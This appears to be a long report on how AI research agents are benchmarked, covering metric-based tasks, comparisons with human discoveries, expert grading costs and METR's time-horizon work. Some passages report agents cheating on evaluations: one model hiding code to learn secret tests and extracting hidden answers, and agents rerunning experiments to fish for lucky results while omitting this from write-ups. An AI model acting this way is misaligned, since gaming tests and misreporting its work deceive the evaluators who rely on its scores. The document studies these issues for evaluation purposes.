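Evaluators can already give AI judges the checks that a person could confirm by running a program or looking something up, such as whether the numbers in a paper match its logs, whether the references exist, whether the test data overlap with the training data, and whether the planned experiments ran. A judge that finds a fault can point to the line of code or supply a script, so an expert can confirm it in minutes. A verdict of "no faults found" comes with no such proof, so experts should still examine a random sample of the papers that pass. A judge's error rate may be unknown even for the faults it reports. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* describes 50 AI-built packages that link papers' claims to code and reruns, but experts have yet to decide how many of the reported problems are real.

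An AI judge can do most of the marking on rubric items that need some interpretation, such as whether the agent chose a suitable method, if experts also mark a sample from every agent. The evaluator can then publish how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails items for each agent, and correct the scores. If these error rates differ between agents, the uncorrected ranking is unreliable.

Experts still have to decide whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. Of 552 abstracts with null results in the 936-agent study, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Models can sometimes spot this mistake in others' work. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues did, but it listed the objection among minor complaints. Experts also have to judge novelty and significance, which *The Last Human-Written Paper* leaves to human reviewers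 because there is no automatic check to test a judge against. Experts still need to read proposals that a model has approved, since most models approve bad ones too.

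## How much of research can be scored without expert judgement?

Evaluators have three main ways of avoiding a subjective score. They can measure how much an agent improves a fixed metric, compare its result with what human researchers achieved, or compare its ideas with the field's later work. All three still need experts to choose the problems, supply the solutions for comparison, and often check the results.

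### Improvement on a fixed metric

For RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the seven problems. Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on how much time they had. With two hours each per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours each in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

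A result in minutes on one problem can't be averaged with a result in percentage points on another. Evaluators therefore put results on a common scale:

score = (x − b) / (r − b)

Here x is the agent's result, b is the starting solution's result, and r is the result of a human reference solution. A score of 0 means no improvement, 1 means the agent matched the reference, and anything above 1 means it did better. Suppose a training script takes 60 minutes and an expert cuts that to 40. An agent that cuts it to 45 minutes scores (45 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 0.75, and one that cuts it to 30 scores 1.5.

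The score depends heavily on the reference. If the expert had only reached 55 minutes, the agent's 45 would have scored 3. Some evaluators use a ceiling as the reference instead of the expert's result. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, uses exact limits where they exist, such as solving every chess puzzle in a set. Elsewhere it uses estimated hardware limits, or the best known result plus a margin. If the fastest possible script took 20 minutes, the agent's 45 would score 0.375 and the expert's 40 would score 0.5. *OWE-Bench* warns that such scores are not percentages of human capability.

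REE, published in November 2026, shows how far agents have come since RE-Bench. Its 100 problems come from active research in 23 domains, and experts in each domain reviewed them. An agent receives a working solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved the 86% success rate mentioned earlier, and GPT-6.1 Sol achieved the 81%. On average, both beat the expert solution within the first two hours. The success rates count a narrow win the same as a large one.

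The problems are verifiable tasks because they have a fixed metric, although Xuan calls them open-ended and an agent can improve its solution in many different ways. The agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined methods that the field already used. This is useful, and many human papers do the same, but it is weak evidence that the agents can find a new method when the known ones fail.

Results on building AI systems are similar, though less even. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built systems on all six tasks, with an overall index of 1.25. The other ten agents averaged 0.60, and six of the 11 agents scored zero on the inference (running a finished model) task.

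A fixed metric also doesn't show whether a task still resembles the research it came from. *RSI-Forge* (2026) turns published papers into tasks that a program can score, and limits computing power to keep the tasks affordable. An agent that beats the reproduced baseline therefore hasn't necessarily advanced the original research problem. Experts rated 90 of the 180 tasks, not the agents' answers to them. They gave lower ratings for faithfulness to the source paper and for room for further improvement, and their ratings disagreed with those of automated judges.

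Someone also has to decide which ways of raising the score are legitimate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. The scoring program could not determine how those attempts should count.

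### Matching a human discovery

An agent can often improve a metric by careful tuning. In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye instead tested whether agents could match a human discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

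The results fit the same scale, with SDPO as the reference. If the existing method scores 50 on a test and SDPO scores 60, a new method that scores 53.5 achieves 35% of SDPO's improvement. Sol's method achieved that percentage on a generous assessment, but it also made training significantly slower. Correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains that the task did not allow reduces the figure to the 15% mentioned earlier, or a score of 51.5 in this example. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

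Both agents had reported more than that because of the near-identical reruns described earlier. If chance made results in the example vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs of a useless method would score about 53 on average, which would look like 30% of SDPO's improvement. The transcripts show that both agents recognised the problem and carried on. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

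A program could correct for this by running each final method several more times and averaging the results. Other faults took a human reader to catch. Both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. A program can measure how much a method helps, but someone who knows the literature has to judge whether it is new.

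Without expert judgement, the highest score would have been the most misleading. Newer models came out before the study was finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in connection with its method, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to its memory of SDPO. No model fully matched SDPO, not even Fable 5 when it had the paper's text, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

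Owen and Bye compared the agents with a published success, and other people working on the same problem may have found nothing, so the 15% doesn't mean that an agent is 15% as good as a human researcher. A fairer comparison would give several researchers the same task and budget. The result also covers only one discovery, and agents might do better or worse on another.

FrontierCS 2, a Berkeley benchmark, uses many more papers than InnovationEval, and agents do much better on it. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the benchmark removes the code for a paper's main contribution and gives an agent five hours, without internet access, to write something better. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 papers. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that attempted InnovationEval without having seen the paper, but the tasks are also narrower. The surrounding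 code stays in place, so the agent knows where the improvement belongs.

### Measuring experimental skill as saved computing time

Final results don't show whether an agent chose its experiments well, since good programming can make up for poor choices. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two skills. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always built on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model under test then decides what to try next.

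Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions as the models on eight tasks, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard for that task. People and models had 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a powerful graphics processor, and could run only one experiment at a time.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

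compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time to reach the same score

Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours, and the model reaches 1.0 after 20. The multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2, even if the model goes on to score 1.5. If a weaker model finishes with 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 0.6 after 10, its multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. Models far above or below the experts are hard to compare with them directly, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then convert the results into human terms.

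They also report a performance multiplier, which scores the final result regardless of time on the scale described earlier, where the best expert scores 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
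| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |

The intervals are wide mainly because the multipliers differ between tasks, often by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn combine them with a geometric mean. If a model has a multiplier of 8 on one task and 0.5 on another, the geometric mean is √(8 × 0.5) = 2. Adding a third task with a multiplier of 0.25 would lower it to 1. There are only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one), so a different selection could change the result a lot.

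Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as the experts, but its final results were only 14% better on this scale. The two figures can differ this much because progress usually slows toward the end of a project. Suppose an expert reaches 0.95 after 15 hours and needs another 25 to reach 1.0. A model that is always 0.05 ahead will reach 1.0 after 15 hours, which gives it a compute multiplier of about 2.7 but a performance multiplier of only 1.05. The trend also depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, while the performance multiplier has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

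The comparison favours the humans, because the model is measured against the best human attempt on each task, not the average one, and had a much smaller budget. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's run $9,123, so a model with an equal budget might do better still.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, and its tasks may not require much invention. Another AI model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their methods were, and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either, so the lack of invention may not be a weakness peculiar to AI. Most human submissions combined known components, as did most submissions from the more efficient model runs. With 40 hours on one processor, that may be the best strategy.

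The transcripts show a difference in judgement between the human experts and Fable 5.1. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also combined several training runs in one experiment, while people usually made one change at a time.

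Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four tasks in which they withheld the metric and the validation data, and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the metric. In nearly every run, the model built its own test. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of the training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

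The experiments' results were also used to score another part of research judgement, predicting what an experiment will show. Models read the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same project, and predicted each score. Perfect prediction is impossible because identical experiments give slightly different results, so the team repeated 24 of them nine times each to estimate the unavoidable error. The models' error is about halfway between that minimum and the error from assuming that the last score will repeat.

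The parts that TasteVal doesn't measure matter for forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI could speed up its own development. This raised the estimated chance that improving research taste alone would make progress faster and faster from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that models get better at choosing problems as quickly as they get better at choosing experiments. If they improve more slowly at choosing problems, 88% is too high.

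### Later research as the answer key

A program cannot score the choice of a research problem at the time it is made. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead used later research as the standard. They had six language models write research proposals from the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with papers published between January and August 2026.

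One comparison covers the sources that a proposal and a paper cite, and the other covers their ideas. To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language model judge then decides which headings match. Rarer matches count for more. A heading's weight is −log₂ of the share of human papers that match another human paper on it, so a share of one in four gives a weight of 2 and a share of one in 32 gives a weight of 5. The idea score is the weighted share of the human papers' content that at least one proposal matches.

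On average, the models reached 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match each other, which is about 11% to 14% for ideas, so the models' proposals matched only about 2% of the content of the human papers.

The human papers had some advantages. Each area had between 1,136 and 5,188 of them, compared with 300 proposals in each set, so a human paper had more chances of a match. Human researchers could also read new work as it appeared in 2026. The number of documents doesn't explain the gap, though. When Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were human papers, the scores levelled off well below the human level. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, so the results are not a test of the strongest agents of late 2026.

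The proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem and its motivation than on the approach. For example, a language model slows down when it has to load some of its specialised parts from slower memory. One human paper addresses this by retraining the component that selects those parts so that it reuses recent ones. One AI proposal for the same problem leaves the model unchanged, predicts which parts the model will need, and loads them in advance. The benchmark counts this as a different approach, but can't measure which would work better.

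What a field did next is useful but imperfect evidence of what it should have done. Researchers spend months of their own time on a project, which takes more conviction than giving a proposal a high mark. New research also provides fresh answers every year, so models can't memorise them in advance. But researchers' choices also depend on fashion, funding and the equipment they have. Failed projects often go unpublished, and good ideas can go unpursued for decades. A proposal that nobody pursued may therefore be bad, ahead of its time, or merely unfashionable.

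Zhong and colleagues still needed expert judgement. Eleven expert reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. Half of the documents in each group had a match in the other group.

| Average score (of 100) | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals with a match | 54 | 39 |
| Proposals without a match | 47 | 38 |
| Human papers with a match | 69 | 50 |
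| Human papers without a match | 72 | 49 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The table supports this only slightly. Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals less likely to succeed, but gave them almost the same overall score as the matched ones. An average can also hide a few excellent ideas, and finding those is the main reason to look at what a field has neglected. The blinding was imperfect, since reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written. Their ratings of expected success were also forecasts, and similar forecasts predicted little in the study by Si and colleagues, where researchers carried out the ideas.

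Comparing two of the models gives stronger evidence against the answer key. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating from the reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. The gap between the two models is large, though each had only 16 proposals in the review. Vague proposals may match more papers than precise ones do. Matching what researchers did next seems to be a poor measure of the quality of individual proposals. It is better suited to showing whether a whole set of proposals covers the same range of work as a field.

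The answer key may also become less independent. Zhong and colleagues note that agents' work has begun to enter the scientific literature. As their share of it grows, a match between a proposal and a later paper may show only that two AI systems had the same idea.

### Why agents can beat experts on a metric and still have their papers rejected

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that results on verifiable tasks have led to speculation that AI will soon automate AI research. Yet no paper in the study by Lee and colleagues met all of the scientists' conditions, and the authors in the shadow evaluations rejected both papers they graded. These findings are compatible because the two kinds of test reward different things.

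The same agent can do very well on tasks scored by a fixed metric and poorly on research papers. With a fixed metric, only the best attempt counts, and the agent can use the score to identify it. In a paper, one bad decision can invalidate the conclusion. Suppose an agent makes a sound decision 80% of the time. If it makes five separate attempts to improve a metric and only one has to work, it will almost certainly succeed. If a paper's conclusion depends on five decisions, all five will be sound only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

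Experts also ask whether a result is new and whether it matters. REE's scoring program gives full credit to a solution that adapts a known method if it beats the expert's solution. A conference reviewer may give the same solution a low mark for originality, and both scores can be correct.

The TasteVal runs without a metric are the most direct evidence that agents rely on feedback from a score, because the models and the underlying problems stayed the same. Evaluators could extend that test by removing first the metric, then the baseline, and finally the research question. A program could still score the earlier versions against a hidden metric, so experts would have to grade only the last one. The results would show where agents begin to fail, which is hard to learn from separate benchmarks because they differ in subjects, models and budgets.

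## Why have general benchmarks for research agents been slow to appear?

A general benchmark would give every agent the same broad sample of research and produce scores that readers could compare across subjects and years. It would have to meet four requirements:

- many fields, so that a high score doesn't just reflect skill at machine learning
- the whole course of a project, from choosing a question to writing up the answer
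- open-ended questions as well as verifiable tasks
- scores that mean the same in every field, and the same next year as this year

Evaluators have met most of the requirements for a general benchmark separately, but meeting them together is much harder. Scores are easiest to compare when a program computes them, but answers to open-ended questions need experts to grade them. Each expert knows only a few fields, and experts in different fields don't share a grading standard.

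### What the existing suites cover

*AstaBench* (2025), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, is one of the broadest attempts. Its about 2,400 problems form 11 benchmarks in four areas: understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and end-to-end discovery. Many of the problems come from real requests by users of Ai2's agents. All agents can use the same search tool, which returns only papers from before a set date. The leaderboard shows cost next to accuracy, because an agent can often raise its score by answering the same question many times and taking a majority vote.

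Ai2 first tested 57 agents, of which only 18 could attempt all four areas. Its own agent, Asta v0, scored highest at 53.0%, followed by a general-purpose agent running on GPT-5 at 43.3%. No agent scored above 34% on data analysis. These results date from August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

An AI judge grades each AstaBench answer against a rubric that describes a good answer to that question. This makes it practical to grade thousands of problems, but it limits how open-ended the problems can be. Ai2 says it is still refining how it grades discovery tasks and plans to cover fields such as biomedicine in more depth.

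The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that works to make research more transparent, plans to test agents on more of what researchers do. Its project, *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, covers replicating published studies, reviewing finished research, and generating new research. The first benchmark, ReplicatorBench, covers replication in the social and behavioural sciences. An agent has to find the right information, register a plan before the analysis, carry out the plan, and interpret the result against the original claim.

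The Center is now developing a benchmark for robustness, which is whether a finding holds up when researchers analyse the same data in other reasonable ways. It will compare the variation among agents' analyses with the variation among human analysts', and check whether agents justify their choices. This could be a useful way to test judgement when there is no single right answer. The benchmarks for reviewing and generating research, the most open-ended part of the plan, are still to come.

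The table compares these two projects with three evaluations described earlier.

| Suite | Fields | Part of a project | Open-ended questions | Basis for comparing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstaBench | Several, with biomedicine to expand | Separate steps, plus some end-to-end tasks | Partly | Same tools, with costs reported |
| Center for Open Science, so far | Social and behavioural science | A replication, from plan to interpretation | No | Original claims and human replications |
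| *Into the Unknown* | Several sciences | Everything after the choice of direction | About half | Each scientist's own conditions |
| Shadow evaluations | Machine learning | Everything after the choice of question | Yes | One conference's scale, one grader per paper |
| REE | 23 domains | Improving a working solution | No | A fixed metric and an expert's solution |

None of the five suites meets all four requirements. The suites whose questions are most open-ended are also the smallest. The shadow evaluations had two questions and *Into the Unknown* had 15, compared with 100 problems in REE and more than 2,400 in AstaBench.

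### What expert grading would cost

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, five agents attempt each task once, and three experts spend six hours grading each result. The grading takes 100 × 5 × 3 × 6 = 9,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, it costs $900,000. Each additional agent adds 1,800 hours, and using six experts per result would double these figures.

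Six hours is not a generous allowance. The experts in the shadow evaluations needed days for a review.

By the Spearman–Brown formula, more graders make each result's score more reliable. But a benchmark mainly reports each agent's average over many tasks, and more graders do much less for that. If 0.4 of the variance in single scores comes from real differences between an agent's results and 0.6 from grading error, then with n tasks and k graders

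variance of the agent's average = 0.4/n + 0.6/(n·k)

Extra graders shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both. The margins below are in standard deviations of a single score.

| Design | Expert hours, five agents | Reliability of one result's score | 95% margin on an agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 3 graders | 9,000 | 0.67 | ±0.15 |
| 100 tasks, 6 graders | 18,000 | 0.80 | ±0.14 |
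| 200 tasks, 3 graders | 18,000 | 0.67 | ±0.11 |

An evaluator with money for 18,000 hours should therefore usually spend it on more tasks, unless each paper's score matters. The calculation assumes that grading errors are independent, so it fails if one harsh expert grades most of an agent's work. It also leaves out the time experts spend writing the tasks.

Covering many fields raises the cost further, because each field needs enough tasks of its own. If the 100 tasks are split evenly over ten fields, each field has ten, and with three graders the margin of error on an agent's average score within a field is about half a standard deviation. That is too wide to tell whether an agent is better at chemistry than at economics.

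AI judges would cut the bill, but experts would still have to check a sample of their marks in every field.

### Questions go stale

A research question stops being a fair test once its answer is public. Even the questions in the shadow evaluations are fair only until the human papers appear. An evaluator can instead keep the questions secret, but this makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them.

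The other remedy is to replace questions regularly. Ai2 plans to release problems based on science newer than the models' training data. But if this year's questions are harder than last year's, a better agent could get a lower score. Some agents have to attempt both sets to separate differences in the agents' ability from differences in the questions' difficulty. In the budget above, replacing 30 of the 100 tasks and running the five existing agents on the new ones would take another 2,700 expert hours.

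Even a small revision to a benchmark can make new scores incomparable with old ones. In October 2025, Ai2 reworded the instructions for two AstaBench search tasks to match the scoring more fairly. General-purpose agents did better on one task and had mixed results on the other, and the cost of running both roughly doubled. Ai2 says that its main conclusions still hold, but old and new scores on those tasks can't be compared.

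Statistical methods can make results from different benchmarks partly comparable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links many benchmarks into one long scale. If a model scores 80% on an old test and 30% on a new one, the new test is evidently harder, and other models' results on it can go on the same scale after a correction for the difference. The method needs enough models that have taken both tests, and the combined scale can't cover a kind of research that none of the benchmarks includes.

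### Fields have no common unit

Fields differ in how long a study takes, how much evidence it needs and how much novelty a good journal expects, so a score of 4 on a machine-learning conference form has no obvious equivalent in plasma physics.

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at a common unit. It is the time skilled people take to do tasks that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes it as a hoped-for "omnibenchmark" that would measure almost any model on almost any task in units of human time.

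Time horizons use the same unit across fields, but the results depend heavily on the field. METR (2026) notes that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. A single average over those fields would mostly reflect how many tasks of each kind the evaluator included.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It finds that tasks that take people two minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

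Open-ended research tasks may have no single human completion time, and better statistics can't fix that. One scientist might answer a question in a week while another spends a year on it without success. An evaluator could instead have experts compare agents' papers with human papers from the same field, and report how often they prefer the agents' papers. Grading one human paper per task would take as long as grading another agent, 1,800 hours in the example. Even then, beating half the human papers might be harder in one field than in another.

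Epoch AI found a simpler way to set a shared standard for a narrow purpose. Its automation test covered five kinds of work, including graphic design, data-centre research and research design, and Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received about the same background information as a new employee would. The scores share a standard because one employer set it, but science as a whole has no equivalent employer.

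### Long runs and tasks that models outgrow

If each run had the same $3,000 model budget as a shadow evaluation, the 500 runs in the example would cost up to $1.5 million, or about $600,000 if agents spent the same share of the budget as they did in that study. Running every task three times to average out luck, and grading all the results, would raise the expert time from 9,000 hours to 27,000.

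The models keep improving while evaluators build the test. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubling every four months. If that continues, the length will grow eightfold in a year, so a team that spends a year building a test with eight-hour tasks could need 64-hour tasks by the time it finishes.

METR tries to allow for this by writing tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within one to two years. Critics think it has been too slow. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that benchmarks will soon need tasks that take 16 hours to five days, and that METR added few tasks between 2025 and 2026. The essay also objects that METR doesn't test Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that many programmers use, even though better scaffolds produced much of the practical progress in that period.

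Long tasks are expensive even when a program can score them, because people have to attempt them too. For 50 tasks of 32 hours each, just two human attempts per task would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. With too few of the longest tasks, estimates become very imprecise. Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

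Time horizons may also become less meaningful as a measure when tasks get longer. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who wonders whether the concept "starts to break down" once tasks take several weeks of full-time work. People usually divide a project that long among colleagues and change its goals along the way.

A general benchmark would have to cope with tasks that are too hard as well as tasks that are too easy. Ho and colleagues point out that a bad model and a much worse one can both score 0%, which hides the difference between them. On *Into the Unknown*, every agent scored zero under the strict rule, while models of the same generation were beating experts on most of REE. A suite that combined such tasks would have many that nearly every agent passes and many that nearly every agent fails, and neither group would help to rank the agents.

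### What researchers wanted in 2024, and what followed

Researchers asked for open-ended tests before agents could make much progress on them. In *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight AI researchers and engineers described their work and commented on evaluations then under development. The tasks included implementing a more efficient component of a language model and debugging code for graphics processors. Six of the eight expected that AI systems able to solve such tasks could automate a significant part of AI research and development. The other two disagreed, arguing that research depends on harder, more open-ended work.

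The interviewees proposed several tests of that harder work. In one, an agent would run into obstacles in a research project and suggest follow-up experiments. In another, it would improve a key performance measure in a large project. Evaluators have found the second kind easier to build because a program can score the result, even though the agent has great freedom in its approach. The first kind still needs someone to judge whether the suggested experiments are a good idea.

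The eight interviewees disagreed about what a benchmark should measure, partly because they expected different amounts of automation. Five suggested measuring how much AI tools raise researchers' productivity instead of testing agents that work alone. The two who expected the least automation pressed hardest for this, while the two who expected the most wanted tests of autonomous agents. Eight interviews are too few to show what the field as a whole wanted.

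In June 2026, Epoch AI took up the more basic question of what work a benchmark of AI research should cover. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after a US database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. That database describes computer scientists' work too broadly to help in choosing test tasks, with entries such as analysing problems to develop solutions. Epoch AI's version divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The category for running experiments, for example, has separate entries for monitoring training runs, maintaining hardware and keeping finished models available to users.

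Its authors split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the two parts at very different times. They took particular care with decisions that need taste, such as whether to scale up a training method. They then rated how automated each task already was, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4, it completes most of the task while a person supervises.

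The list could show which parts of the job a benchmark leaves out. Epoch AI worries about "streetlighting", its term for extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. That worry has some basis, since Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. It warned that progress on other work may not have sped up in the same way.

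The taxonomy is not a test. Its ratings cover only one field and are the authors' opinions, which they call quite subjective. The taxonomy also describes how people do research now. An AI system might not need to write memos for colleagues, or might make progress in a way that doesn't resemble human research at all.

Epoch AI also reviews existing benchmarks. Of the eight it reported on in October 2026, it graded one as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", and there was too little information supplied to grade the other four. The eight are not a random sample and may not resemble tests of open-ended research. Still, if only one of eight could be confirmed, someone building a general test from parts of existing benchmarks would have to check each part first.

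### METR's November 2026 update

METR has tried to extend a successful benchmark of verifiable tasks toward work that needs judgement. Its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents tests of publicly available models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research.

The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. Progress on the verifiable tasks still follows an exponential trend, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Results were weaker on work that needed judgement.

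In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR does similar work itself, so the graders knew what a useful design would look like. METR describes clear progress, with newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America also reports, in its summary of the story, that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful.

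The two statements give quite different impressions, but they could both be true if the bar was a competent design and "useful" meant one that METR would want to build. METR's own phrases are the better guide to the trend, since a count of zero useful designs would hide any improvement below that level. Still, a small change in the graders or the standard could reverse a verdict of "borderline".

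In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This result is relevant to AI judges as well as to research agents.

Capabilities are getting harder to measure for several reasons. One is the length of the new tasks, which makes METR rely on estimates of how long people would take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how errors in human times affect the results. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than its figure for any one model, unless more skilled people tended to attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler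 could not test.

Long or open-ended work is also harder to score, because capable people may disagree about whether it was done well. Some agents cheat, so evaluators have to read logs before accepting a passing score. Models also do best on the tasks that are easiest to score. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgement.

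Adding more tasks may not solve this problem soon. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and people disagree about why. The employees' tasks are both harder and less verifiable, so it is unclear from the gap alone which difference matters more. Sayash Kapoor, whose team ran the shadow evaluations, welcomed METR's more creative tests but said much more work is needed.

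### Is one general score the right aim?

The slowness may be partly a sensible choice, because an average over all of research can hide the weakness that matters most. Suppose two agents both average 60 out of 100 across Epoch AI's six categories, but one scores 60 in every category while the other scores 90 in four and 0 in two. The second agent could never finish a project alone but might greatly help a human team. A forecaster would draw opposite conclusions about the two agents, and a company deciding what to delegate would need the six separate scores.

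Partial methods can also measure things that no benchmark of autonomous agents can, such as how much faster people work with one model than with another. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

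This is the sort of productivity measure that most of Owen's interviewees wanted. Random assignment makes it unlikely that better researchers happened to choose the better model. But METR calls the study a pilot, the task has a fixed metric, and the result compares two models with each other rather than with unaided work. Measuring productivity in ordinary work is harder. METR (2026) notes in a February report that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes.

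Evaluators have many such methods. Import AI describes 14 ways of measuring AI research and development. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, information from companies on how they use agents, and public evidence. One challenge was to work out how to mimic sunlight. A conclusion is safer when several methods with different weaknesses support it than when it rests on a single score.

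There are still good arguments for a general benchmark. Without one, developers can publicise whichever partial test their agent does best on. A fixed suite also makes trends visible. If evaluators change their mix of methods every year, readers can't tell whether the agents have improved or the results differ because the methods changed. Combining evidence from several methods also requires judgement, as METR found when it assessed Anthropic.

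A fixed set of partial tests with separate scores would address much of this. It might include a metric-based suite like REE, a test of choosing experiments like TasteVal, a few shadow evaluations in each of several fields, and a randomised productivity study. Developers would have to report all the results, and evaluators could replace stale questions in one part without changing the rest. With three graders per task and six hours per review, replacing the 100 expert-graded tasks with 20 shadow evaluations would cut the expert time needed for each new model from 1,800 hours to 360.
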